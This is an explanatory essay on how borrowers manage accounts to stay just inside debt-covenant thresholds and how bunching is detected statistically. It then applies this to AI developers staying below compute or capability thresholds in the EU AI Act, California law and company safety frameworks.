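# How firms stay just short of thresholds that shift control, and how AI developers could do the same

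## How a threshold moves control from one party to another

Many contracts and regulations give one party power over another's decisions once a measured number crosses a stated line. The line is a control-shifting threshold, and the number is the trigger metric. Bank loans have long contained such thresholds. Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) now contain lines that look similar, though most have weaker effects. Anyone subject to such a line has a reason to stay just on the safe side of it. Metric management means any way of doing that, from changing the accounts to changing the business itself, and much of it breaks no rule.

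Suppose a manufacturer borrows from a bank and promises to keep its net worth (what it owns minus what it owes) above $100 million. If it reports $101 million at the end of the quarter, its managers go on deciding what to build and how much to spend. At $99 million, the company would have practically the same factories, customers and prospects, and would still have paid every instalment on time, but the bank could demand the whole loan back at once. Few borrowers can find that much cash at short notice, so the managers would have to ask the bank to hold off, and the bank could set conditions for doing so.

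### Covenants and technical default

The promise about net worth is a covenant, a term of the loan contract that binds the borrower while the loan runs. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, distinguish affirmative covenants, which require actions such as filing accounts and paying taxes, from negative covenants, which forbid actions such as selling off assets. The covenants that work as thresholds are financial covenants, which set limits on accounting figures. A borrower that has paid all the interest and principal due but breaks any other covenant is in technical default.

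Control shifts abruptly when a firm falls below the threshold, however small the shortfall. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) gives the example of a firm required to keep its net worth at or above $1 billion. The firm should be much the same at $1.05 billion as at $0.95 billion, except that at the lower figure the creditor holds the control rights.

A borrower agrees to such a term because it makes a loan easier to get. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, draw on a theory of contracts that the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton set out in 1992. Managers and lenders want different things, and this matters most when results are poor, because managers may then gamble with money that the lender stands to lose. A lender is more willing to lend if it knows it can step in at that point, so managers agree to give up some control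 when results are poor and keep it otherwise.

Firms often breach covenants, but a breach seldom ruins them. Roberts and Sufi found that more than a quarter of listed American firms reported one between 1996 and 2005. Lenders almost always waive the breach, but they impose stricter terms in return. Digital Generation Systems broke a covenant on its leverage in September 2005 and got a waiver in November. Nini and colleagues report that in return the lenders cut its credit line from $15.0 million to $4.5 million, added a percentage point to the interest rate and halved the capital spending they would allow. They also began to check that spending every quarter instead of every year.

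Managers also have a more personal reason to avoid a breach. In the same study, boards forced out about 1.5 percent of chief executives per quarter in the year before a breach, and nearly 4 percent in the quarter after it. Some of those executives would have lost their jobs anyway, since breaches follow bad results, but the rate had been flat through four quarters of declining results and rose only when the breach came. Shareholders' returns in the months after the breach ran about five percentage points a year above the benchmark. A breach can therefore hurt the people who prepare the numbers even where the owners gain from it.

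### The six parts of a trigger

Any trigger in a loan or a law has six parts: a metric, its definition, the party that measures it, a level, a test date, and a consequence with its waiver rights.

The metric is the quantity being measured, here net worth. The definition is the set of rules for computing it, which can vary between contracts. "Debt", for example, may mean long-term debt in one contract and total, funded or secured debt in another. Chava and Roberts studied only net worth and the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), partly because those measures are standard.

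The measurer is whoever calculates the figure. In a loan this is usually the borrower, which sends the lender regular compliance reports and must report any breach immediately. The level is the threshold's value, $100 million in the example. Some contracts raise it on a schedule or as the firm's income grows. Lenders tend to set the level close to the firm's starting position. In the loans that Chava and Roberts examined, the initial gap between a firm's net worth and the covenant level averaged about 0.7 standard deviations of that firm's net worth, so a run of ordinary bad luck could put the firm in breach.

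The test date affects whether a firm can avoid the test. Bank loans mostly carry maintenance covenants, which the borrower must satisfy every quarter. Bonds mostly carry incurrence covenants, which apply only when the borrower takes a particular action, such as issuing new debt, so a firm can avoid the test by not taking that action. The last element is the consequence, which in a loan is the lender's right to demand repayment, together with the rules on who may waive that right and on what terms.

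A borrower that expects to fall $1 million short can try to influence nearly any of these. It can book income earlier, cut its research budget, negotiate for a more lenient definition when it signs the loan, or try to have the test done on a more favorable date.

### Thresholds for AI developers

AI rules use two main kinds of threshold. The first, a compute threshold, is a legal line set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers use it because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and developers can estimate the figure before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

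A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Developers write these thresholds into their own safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include a commitment to stop deployment, or even development, if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready. They also include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model, which depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do.

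The two kinds divide into the six parts as follows. The compute entries follow the EU's rule, including the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

| Part | EU compute threshold | Developer's capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Operations used in training | Performance on tests of a dangerous ability |
| Definition | Cumulative computation across the model's training | The developer's description of the ability and choice of tests |
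| Measurer | The developer, which notifies the Commission | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Level | 10^25 operations; the Commission can amend it | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Test date | Notice within two weeks of crossing, or of learning that the model will cross | Points the developer picks, such as before release |
| Consequence and waiver | Extra safety duties; the developer may argue that its model is an exception | Stronger safeguards or a halt; the developer can revise its own policy |

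Regulators could pick other metrics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) considers the size of the developer, the cost of the model, its test results and its number of users. The report advises against using training compute alone, partly because compute is a poor guide to how people will use a model. It also points out that compute is known before training, test results after it, and effects on the public only after release.

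### Triggers for duties and triggers for control

A threshold can be a trigger for duties or a trigger for control. A trigger for duties obliges the party that crosses it to do something, such as write a report or add a safeguard, but leaves that party in charge. A trigger for control gives somebody else the decision, or a veto over it. The difference is whether anyone else can say no once the party has crossed. The bank can say no to a borrower, but under most present rules nobody outside an AI company can say no to the developer.

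Under the EU's rule, a developer above the line must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission also has a power that goes further than these duties. According to its *Article 93* page, it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". This is closer to a lender's rights than anything else in the AI laws now in force. But passing 10^25 operations doesn't trigger this power automatically, and a developer just over the line keeps its say over release until officials decide to use it.

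California's law does not go as far. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, sets thresholds at 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A developer above both must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when it releases them, and tell the state about serious incidents. The developer sets the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and no state official has a say in whether a model is released. New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law after an amendment, which IAPP's *The new frontier* dates to March 2026.

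The companies' own frameworks can have heavier consequences on paper, since a pause in training may hurt a developer far more than having to file a report. Yet the developer makes the promise and can withdraw it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic did so in February 2026, replacing a fixed pause trigger with more flexible responses. Its new policy does move some decisions upward, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in certain cases. But both are part of Anthropic's own governance, whereas a borrower needs the bank's consent to change a covenant. This is probably the largest difference between the two settings. Because a developer can change its own rule openly, it has less need to stay just short of the threshold unnoticed.

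Proposals in Washington would make AI triggers more like those in lending. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut a model down in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a power to block the release of models that the government judges unsafe, with a right of appeal to a federal court. A draft from Anthropic would allow blocking only above a stated level of threatened harm, which TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives as $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. These proposals would transfer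 real control to the government, but the trigger would be a forecast of harm instead of a figure on a balance sheet, and much of the evidence for the forecast would come from the developer's own tests.

### The argument for expecting metric management

The case that parties will manage their way around a threshold rests on four premises:

1. Crossing is costly to the party.
2. The party can influence the metric, its definition or the date of the test.
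3. Using that influence costs less than crossing.
4. The other side cannot easily see it.

If all four premises hold, more parties should end up just short of the threshold than would by chance. Later sections test the premises, first on loans and regulated firms and then on AI developers.

A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let *C* be the cost of crossing, *M* the cost of moving the metric to the safe side, *q* the probability that the other side finds out, and *F* the extra penalty if it does. A party that is found out bears the penalty and the cost of crossing as well. Managing the metric then pays when

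*M* + *q*(*C* + *F*) < *C*.

A borrower might face a cost of $2 million for crossing the threshold, $0.3 million for closing the gap, and an extra penalty of $3 million if discovered. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, managing the metric costs $1.3 million on average, which is cheaper than admitting the breach. At 40 percent it costs $2.3 million, and the borrower does better to admit the breach. *M* grows as the gap widens, whereas *C* applies in full once the borrower crosses the threshold and, in this simple case, stays the same however far past it the borrower falls. Borrowers that would otherwise have missed narrowly therefore gain the most from managing the metric.

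Each of the premises can fail in some cases. Against the first, Chava and Roberts cite earlier work by Dichev and Skinner, who inferred from the frequency of breaches that lenders do not punish them severely. Chava and Roberts answer that the severity depends on the firm's relationship with its lender. After a breach, investment fell by 1.7 percent of the capital stock per quarter at firms new to their lender, but by only 0.2 percent at firms with a long-standing lender. For AI developers, the burden of crossing a threshold that triggers duties may be modest, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry among observers that even California's thresholds could tempt companies to stay just below them.

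Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the metric. Whoever runs a data centre may be able to check a claim about training compute, and outside testers with access to a model can repeat an evaluation. If neither happens, the regulator has to rely on the developer's claim. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York, which was followed by widespread "null compliance" because companies could decide for themselves that the rule did not apply to them.

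## What bunching is and how it is detected

A single firm's accounts rarely reveal metric management. A net worth of $101 million looks the same whether the firm earned its last million or arranged it. Across many firms, though, the practice should produce more results just on the safe side of a threshold than if the threshold did not exist, often with a gap just beyond it. Economists call this pattern bunching. Nobody observes how many results there would have been without the threshold, and most of the disputes in this field are about how to estimate that number.

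Much of the early work dealt with company profits. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few firms reporting small losses and unusually many reporting small profits. Managers dislike reporting a loss, even a small one that doesn't by itself shift control of the company. The same methods can be applied to thresholds that do shift control.

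### A small model of the gap and the pile-up

Suppose a party's metric would be *x* if it did nothing, and *x* is on the wrong side of the threshold *T*. The party can move the metric by *m* at a cost of *cm*², and it loses *B* (called *C* in the earlier formula) if it crosses. This model ignores the risk of discovery. Because the cost rises with the square of *m*, small shifts are cheap and large ones are expensive. A firm can book one sale a few days early at little cost, but to raise its net worth by a tenth it might have to sell a factory at a bad price.

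The party gains nothing by moving past the threshold, so it closes the whole gap or leaves the metric alone. Closing the gap pays when

*c*(*x* − *T*)² ≤ *B*, that is, when |*x* − *T*| ≤ √(*B*/*c*).

The quantity √(*B*/*c*) is the manipulation range, the largest gap worth closing.

Suppose a borrower must keep its net worth at $100 million or more and would lose $2 million by falling short. Let *c* be 0.5, with amounts in millions, so that a shift of $1 million costs $0.5 million and a shift of $2 million costs $2 million. The range is then √(2/0.5), or $2 million. A borrower at $99 million spends $0.5 million to save $2 million. A borrower at $97 million would need to spend $4.5 million, so it admits the breach. Now suppose there are 1,000 such borrowers, with 40 in each $1 million band of true net worth.

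| Net worth | Borrowers by true value | Borrowers by reported value |
|---|---|---|
| $97–98 million | 40 | 40 |
| $98–99 million | 40 | 0 |
| $99–100 million | 40 | 0 |
| $100–101 million | 40 | 120 |
| $101–102 million | 40 | 40 |

The 80 borrowers from the two emptied bands all report $100 million or slightly more. If the loss from crossing were $8 million instead of $2 million, the emptied range would double to $4 million and 160 borrowers would move. For a ceiling, such as a compute threshold, the pile-up is just below the line and the gap is just above it.

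Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, reason in the same way without specifying a formula for the cost. If the benefit of reaching a target is fixed and the cost grows with the size of the shift, there is a maximum shift worth making. They expect this maximum to be larger at large firms, which have more transactions to rearrange and whose auditors tolerate larger dollar errors. They expect it to be smaller at firms in financial trouble, which have less room to act and less to gain.

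In practice, the range just past a threshold is seldom empty. The loan threshold in the example is a notch, meaning that the cost jumps at the line. Pakistan's income tax used to have many notches, because each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income. Someone just over a line could take home less than someone just under it, so in theory nobody should have earned an amount in that range. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) found clear bunching below the lines, but estimated that about 90 percent of wage earners in those ranges, and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed, had not responded. Much of this seems to have been due to inattention or ignorance of the rules. A company with a finance department probably watches its covenants more closely, but some borrowers will still be unable to react in time.

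### Comparing bins and testing for a jump

The oldest test uses a histogram. Burgstahler and Dichev compared the count in each bin with the average of the counts on either side. If the distribution is smooth, the two should be about equal. Their statistic is

*z* = [*n*ᵢ − (*n*ᵢ₋₁ + *n*ᵢ₊₁)/2] / *s*,

where *n*ᵢ is the count in bin *i*. The standard deviation *s* comes from

*s*² = *Np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + ¼*N*(*p*ᵢ₋₁ + *p*ᵢ₊₁)(1 − *p*ᵢ₋₁ − *p*ᵢ₊₁),

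with *N* the total number of observations and *p*ᵢ the share of them in bin *i*. In the example, the band just above $100 million holds 120 borrowers and its neighbors hold 0 and 40, an average of 20. The difference is 100, *s* is about 10.7, and *z* is about 9.3. Chance alone produces a value beyond 2, in either direction, about one time in twenty. The test somewhat overstates the pile-up here, since only 80 borrowers moved. Their departure emptied one of the neighboring bins that serve as the yardstick.

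Later tests check for a jump at the threshold in the density, the number of observations per unit of the metric. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, builds a fine histogram, smooths it separately on each side of the threshold, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two heights there. McCrary found no significant jump at zero in the density of the Democratic margin in elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where nobody can fine-tune the result. There was strong evidence of a jump in roll-call votes inside the House, where members can bargain and everyone sees how they vote.

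*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) introduced a method that needs no histogram. It fits a smooth curve to the cumulative distribution, the share of observations at or below each value, on each side of the threshold. The slope of the curve is the estimated density. The analyst then has only one setting to choose, the bandwidth, which is how far from the threshold an observation can be and still count.

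All of these tests can miss manipulation that runs in both directions. McCrary gives the example of teachers who deliberately fail some pupils because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number because it would harm them. The two groups cancel out, so the density stays smooth. This matters less for covenants, because borrowers mostly want to move in one direction.

### Estimating how far parties moved

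A significant jump shows that something happens at the threshold, but not how large the response is. To measure the response, researchers estimate a counterfactual distribution, the one that would exist without the threshold. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) did this for American income tax. Most of its thresholds are kinks, where the tax rate on each further dollar rises but the total bill does not jump. Kinks give people much less reason to bunch than notches do. Saez found bunching only where tax liability begins and, among the self-employed, at the first kink of a credit for low earners.

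Let *E* be the excess mass, the observed count near the line minus the counterfactual count, and let *f*₀ be the counterfactual density. The distance Δ over which parties moved is then approximately

Δ = *E* / *f*₀.

In the loan example, 120 borrowers report between $100 million and $101 million and the counterfactual is 40, so *E* is 80. Dividing *E* by 40 borrowers per million dollars gives a manipulation range of $2 million. The calculation recovers only the ratio of *B* to *c*, so a costly breach with expensive adjustments can produce the same pile-up as a mild breach with cheap ones.

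The formula assumes a flat density. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) shows that where the density slopes, the analyst should divide by the average of the densities at the two ends of the stretch that borrowers moved out of. If the true density had fallen from 40 borrowers per million dollars at the line to 24 at $98 million, only 64 borrowers would have moved. Dividing 64 by the average density of 32 gives the correct $2 million, whereas dividing by 40 gives only $1.6 million.

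Kleven and Waseem use the gap as well as the pile-up, which lets them correct for people who fail to react. Suppose half the borrowers within range don't react. The excess falls to 40 and the formula gives $1 million, but 40 borrowers remain in a gap that should be empty. Dividing the estimate by the share that reacted, one half, brings it back to $2 million. Using a correction of this kind, they estimate that bunching in Pakistan would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed without the frictions that kept people from reacting.

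### Patterns that resemble metric management

Several ordinary processes can crowd observations near a threshold. For example, some companies keep spare capital against a bad year and would do so without a covenant. Their buffers add observations some way inside the threshold but give no reason to expect a sharp drop at the threshold itself. Other firms hold a buffer because of the covenant. They cannot control their final figure exactly, so they aim for some slack, the distance between the metric and the threshold. This is metric management, but it spreads out the pile-up and makes it harder to detect.

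Thresholds can also be set near expected values on purpose, as loan covenants tend to be, so many firms would be near the line even if none tried to be. When the distribution peaks right beside the threshold, Burgstahler and Chuk treat a significant result from a bin test as inconclusive, because the count at a peak is higher than the average of the neighboring bins anyway.

Rounding produces false spikes. Lahr (2014), in *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*, examined the gap between firms' earnings per share and analysts' forecasts, where earlier studies had found a break at zero. Analysts usually round their forecasts to the cent, which puts many observations at exactly zero. The break disappeared once Lahr accounted for this rounding.

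Missing data can also create a cliff at a threshold. Stock exchanges' listing rules favor profitable firms, so some firms with small losses never enter the data. *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* (Dechow, Richardson and Tuna, 2003) found that this selection explains part of the pattern in profits. Selection may also contribute to McCrary's result for roll-call votes, since the bills most likely to reach the floor are those that leaders expect to pass narrowly. Similarly, an AI developer that published training compute only for models below a legal threshold would create a cliff in the public data without changing any model.

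The best way to tell whether a threshold causes bunching is to watch what happens when the threshold moves or disappears. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose a tax schedule without notches. Kleven and Waseem found that the pile-ups and gaps at the old thresholds vanished. Habit, rounding or a naturally crowded income level would not explain that change.

Even genuine bunching doesn't show what the firms did. Managers might have changed an accounting estimate or sold more goods. Dechow and colleagues looked at accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or expenses at a different time from the cash and so involve judgment. If managers had used accruals to turn small losses into small profits, firms with small profits should have had unusually high discretionary accruals, and firms with small losses should not. Similar proportions of firms in both groups had high discretionary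 accruals. Dechow and colleagues concede that their measure may be too weak to detect the manipulation, but they also suggest that staff may work harder when a profit is within reach.

Distinguishing real changes in behavior from changes in reporting requires a second source of data. Kleven and Waseem compared the wages employers reported with the taxable income workers declared, and judged about two-thirds of the wage earners' response to be real.

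### The statistical objections

The bin test depends on bin width, which the analyst chooses. The accounting researchers Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the break at zero profit came from dividing earnings by share price and from the choice of sample. The break disappeared when they used undivided dollar earnings in bins of $100,000.

Burgstahler and Chuk reply that a fixed bin width cannot suit firms of very different sizes. The median firm had a market value of $7.5 million in their smallest quarter and nearly $2 billion in their largest. Bins much wider than the manipulation range include so many unmanaged firms that the managed ones are hard to detect, while much narrower bins spread the gap so thinly that no single bin stands out. With bin widths matched to firm size, from $20,000 to $2.5 million, the break was significant in all four groups, although in the smallest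 the peak was next to zero and the result was inconclusive. They also cite Gilliam and colleagues, who found that the break disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American accounting rules, even though the scaling stayed the same.

Lahr instead chooses the bin width from the data, and finds that the older method overstates significance. On a sample close to the original one, the statistics on the two sides of zero shrank from −10.2 and 7.6 to −7.1 and 6.3, but the break remained clear. Degiannakis and co-authors report that Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) also found breaks in debt ratios near loan covenants to be sensitive to bin width.

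A related problem can make excess-mass estimates too low. Analysts usually fit a smooth curve to the counts outside a window around the threshold and extend it across the window. If some of the bunching falls outside the window, it raises the curve, and the estimate leaves out part of the excess. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, the standard method underestimated the response by as much as half in some specifications, and its 95 percent confidence intervals excluded the true value more than 90 percent of the time.

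*On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) raises a more basic problem, which more data would not solve. The size of the pile-up depends on two unknowns, how far people moved and how many would otherwise have been in the range they left. An excess of 80 borrowers could reflect a density of 40 borrowers per $1 million and a shift of $2 million, or a density of 20 and a shift of $4 million. The paper proves that at a kink the whole observed distribution is compatible with any strength of response, unless the analyst assumes something about the unobserved part of the distribution. At a notch, the width of the gap could in theory identify the response, but the paper notes that clean gaps do not appear in practice.

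Several replies accept the mathematics but narrow the criticism's scope. Blomquist and colleagues themselves show that limits on how sharply the hidden density can vary give a range for the response, and that data from two different tax schedules can identify it if preferences stay the same. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) points out that a spike is still compelling evidence of some response, provided the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. It also suggests taking the counterfactual from a period or place without the threshold. The criticism therefore applies mainly to estimates of the response's size, since showing that firms respond to a covenant at all requires much less.

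### Why a dozen developers are too few

These methods were developed on large samples. Lahr used about 175,000 firm-years, and McCrary treats 1,000 observations as a small sample in simulations. By comparison, perhaps a dozen developers work at the frontier of AI.

The simplest test needs no curve fitting. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes an exact binomial test, which counts the observations on each side of the threshold within a narrow window and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. If four developers each had a model near a compute threshold and all four models were below it, that would be weak evidence of bunching, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. At least six models are needed to pass the usual 5 percent standard, and with only six, all of them would have to be below the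 threshold.

Now suppose that all twelve developers are near the line, and that metric management gives each one a 75 percent chance of landing on the safe side. The test detects bunching only if at least ten of the twelve land there, which would happen just 39 percent of the time. Detecting bunching 80 percent of the time would take about 30 observations near the line, or roughly 200 if each developer's chance were 60 percent instead of 75. The full sample would have to be larger in either case, because most observations are not near the line.

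McCrary's test does no better. If the densities on the two sides correspond to *k*₁ and *k*₂ observations per bandwidth, its standard error is approximately √[4.8(1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂)]. With six on each side this is about 1.26, so the estimated density on one side would have to be about twelve times that on the other to be significant. Even that understates the ratio needed, because the formula is an approximation for large samples.

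Finding no bunching would prove equally little. If none of twelve developers bunched, an exact 95 percent confidence interval would still allow a true rate of up to 26 percent. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) shows how the conventional method fails in this case. When a sample contains no bunchers, the method's estimate is zero and its confidence interval shrinks to a single point, which looks like certainty. Yet if the expected number of bunchers is one, a sample will contain none about 37 percent of the time.

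Counting models instead of developers would enlarge the sample, but the same few companies would supply all the models. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) found that standard methods detect bunching too often when researchers treat repeated observations of the same units as independent. A hundred models from twelve developers carry much less information than one model each from a hundred developers. Frontier training runs have also grown quickly, so an earlier year makes a poor counterfactual for a later one.

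For AI, then, the evidence has to come from individual cases. A developer might stop training a model at 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold, because of the law, because the budget ran out or because the model had stopped improving. A histogram cannot distinguish these reasons, but comparing the developer's compute plans from before and after it learned of the threshold might.

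## Evidence from debt covenants

Thousands of companies borrow under covenants and report their figures every quarter, so loans provide the large samples that AI development lacks. Accounting researchers have used these samples to test whether borrowers deliberately stay within their covenants, and most of the evidence suggests that they do. The same research has shown that the standard databases are often wrong about which borrowers are near or past a threshold.

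### The debt covenant hypothesis

In 1978 the accounting researchers Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman began publishing work on why managers choose one accounting method over another. That work led to the debt covenant hypothesis, which is that the closer a firm is to breaching a covenant, the more likely its managers are to choose methods that raise current income. Later researchers use the name more loosely, for anything a borrower does to avoid a breach.

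A direct test requires knowing how close each borrower is to the threshold in its contract. Contracts were hard to collect, so early studies mostly used leverage (debt relative to equity or assets) as a stand-in, assuming that heavily indebted firms must be close to their limits. That assumption is weak, because lenders set each threshold to suit the borrower. A firm with debts of 60 percent of its assets and a limit of 75 percent is much further from its limit than a firm at 30 percent with a limit of 32 percent, but judging by leverage would suggest the opposite. Heavily indebted firms also differ from others in ways that could affect their accounting even without covenants.

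### Bunching in the loan databases

In *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, Dichev and Skinner (2002) used actual covenant thresholds instead of a stand-in. The thresholds came from Dealscan, a commercial database of corporate loans, which gave them a larger and more representative sample than earlier studies had. They could then measure a firm's slack, which is the distance between its financial ratio and the threshold. For example, a firm with a current ratio of 1.40 and a required minimum of 1.25 has slack of 0.15.

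They focused on current-ratio and net-worth covenants, which are common in Dealscan and seemed to mean the same thing in every contract. They tested for bunching at zero slack and found clear support for the hypothesis. They also found that leverage was a fairly noisy indicator of how close a firm was to its covenant limits.

Breaches were still common, often at firms that were not in financial distress. Dichev and Skinner concluded that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires". *Covenant Tightness and Conservatism* (Lu, Sapra and Venugopalan, 2018) reports that 30 percent of the firms in Dichev and Skinner's sample breached a covenant, and that 15 to 20 percent of the loans in Chava and Roberts's data were in breach in any given quarter. It also cites two older studies, which found that about half of the firms in breach got a waiver.

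Lu and colleagues use a model to explain why a lender might write a tight covenant and then waive it. After signing, the borrower can secretly switch to riskier assets, and it can also make a later investment that the lender can observe. A tight covenant often gives the lender the decision about that investment. The lender then faces less risk and accepts a lower repayment, and a borrower that owes less has less reason to switch to riskier assets. The drawback is that some good investments don't happen. In the model, the best covenant is tighter when renegotiation costs less, so frequent breaches followed by waivers can be part of a sensible contract.

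Twenty years after the original study, Bordeman and Demerjian repeated it in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* (2022) and got consistent results. The finding was sensitive to the width of the histogram's bins, but it generally held when they changed that width, the calculation of slack and the statistical test. It also held in new data from 2000 to 2019, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to loans from the 1990s.

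### The exception for debt-to-EBITDA

Bordeman and Demerjian found no support for the hypothesis in the most common financial covenant, a ceiling on the ratio of debt to EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Lenders treat EBITDA as a rough measure of the cash a business generates. Of the loans from 1994 to 2005 that Chava and Roberts tabulated, 7,544 had such a ceiling, 7,196 had a net-worth covenant and 2,098 had a current-ratio covenant.

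Bordeman and Demerjian suggest that covenants differ in how much reason and ability borrowers have to avoid a breach. Ability plausibly does differ. A borrower can protect its net worth by delaying a write-down or selling a building for more than its book value, but neither helps with a debt-to-EBITDA ceiling, since contracts commonly exclude write-downs and gains on asset sales from EBITDA. Lowering the ratio can also be expensive. A firm with $420 million of debt and $100 million of EBITDA has a ratio of 4.2. To meet a ceiling of 4.0, it must raise EBITDA by $5 million or repay $20 million of debt.

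The other explanation is that the bunching exists but does not show up in the data. Goizueta Business School's *Financial covenant violations and private debt contracts* points out that Dealscan lists the covenants in a loan but not how the contract defines each one. Researchers therefore apply standard formulas, such as those in Demerjian and Owens (2016), *Measuring the probability of financial covenant violation in private debt contracts*, to figures from Compustat, a database of company accounts. Definitions of EBITDA vary more across contracts than definitions of net worth, partly because of add-backs, which are expenses the contract lets the borrower exclude. If the formula deducts an expense that the contract adds back, the calculated debt-to-EBITDA ratio will be too high.

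The second explanation is better supported. A 2024 draft, *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations*, used the ratios that borrowers reported and found significant bunching for debt-to-EBITDA. Its sample covers fewer firms and slightly different years, so the comparison isn't exact. But if borrowers had neither the reason nor the ability to manage this ratio, better data should not have revealed bunching.

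### What borrowers' own filings show

The draft compares estimated slack, which comes from the databases, with true slack, which comes from the figures and thresholds that borrowers disclose in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers started with 93,092 quarterly observations of firms from 2000 to 2016. They read 1,000 annual reports to learn how firms word these disclosures, searched all the filings for similar language, and checked by hand the more than 28,000 filings it found. This gave them 18,217 covenant observations from 9,799 firm-quarters.

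They could compute both versions for 14,623 of these observations. Mixing the sources shows where the errors come from.

| Source of the borrower's figure | Source of the threshold | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | Filings | 1.08% |
| Filings | Dealscan | 6.45% |
| Compustat | Filings | 16.80% |
| Compustat | Dealscan | 19.52% |

Nearly 96% of the breaches in the databases were false. Outdated thresholds caused some of the errors, but mismeasured accounts caused more. Even for current-ratio and net-worth covenants, which are supposedly standard, about 90% of estimated breaches were false.

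This happened with Chaparral Energy, an oil and gas company whose loan required a current ratio of at least 1.0. Under ordinary accounting rules, its ratio was 0.69 at the end of 2007, an apparent breach. But the contract counted the unused part of the company's credit line as a current asset, which brought the ratio to 1.49. The researchers read the contracts behind the false current-ratio breaches and found a term of this kind in more than 95 percent of them. Compustat does not record unused credit, so no formula applied to its data can correct for such terms.

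True slack was distributed very differently from estimated slack. In the data used to re-examine Chava and Roberts's study, 30.0 percent of observations fell in the band just on the safe side of the threshold and 0.6 percent in the band just past it. A density test found a break at zero in true slack but none in estimated slack.

Errors in the data can erase bunching in this way even when they are random. In the earlier example of 1,000 borrowers that must keep $100 million of net worth, 80 moved up into the band just above the line and left the two bands below it empty. Suppose a database adds an error of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 million dollars to each borrower's net worth, with equal probability. On average, it will then show 40 borrowers in each of the bands just above and just below the line, exactly as if nobody had moved. It will also show an average of 56 compliant borrowers as in breach,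 but no borrower in breach as compliant, because those still in breach are too far below the line for these errors to lift them over it. In the real data, false breaches were about 78 times as common as missed ones. Some of that imbalance comes from contract terms like Chaparral's, but bunching would produce some of it anyway.

The draft therefore strengthens the hypothesis but casts doubt on the measurements in earlier studies. Random errors blur a break at zero and are unlikely to create one, so the bunching that Dichev and Skinner found probably reflects borrowers whose slack the databases recorded correctly. Where a study found no bunching, as with debt-to-EBITDA, the result is weak evidence that there was none, because errors could have hidden it. A test for bunching below an AI compute threshold would have the same problem. An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two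 cannot distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the test would need the developers' own figures.

### Other explanations for the pile-up

Borrowers have some choice over whether to publish these numbers, and only about a tenth of the firm-quarters in the full sample include them. The SEC expects firms to discuss covenants when they are in breach or reasonably likely to be, so the disclosed numbers come disproportionately from firms close to their limits. This would explain why many observations are near zero, but not why they stop so abruptly at zero, since a firm just past its limit has at least as strong a duty to disclose as one just short of it.

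A firm might still stop publishing its figures when it sees a breach coming. The draft identified 152 cases in which a firm stopped after publishing them for four quarters in a row. In 133 of these, the firm kept stating whether it complied, and the researchers found no sign that the other 19 were more likely to report a breach in the following year. Such concealment seems rare, though the researchers do not rule out selection altogether.

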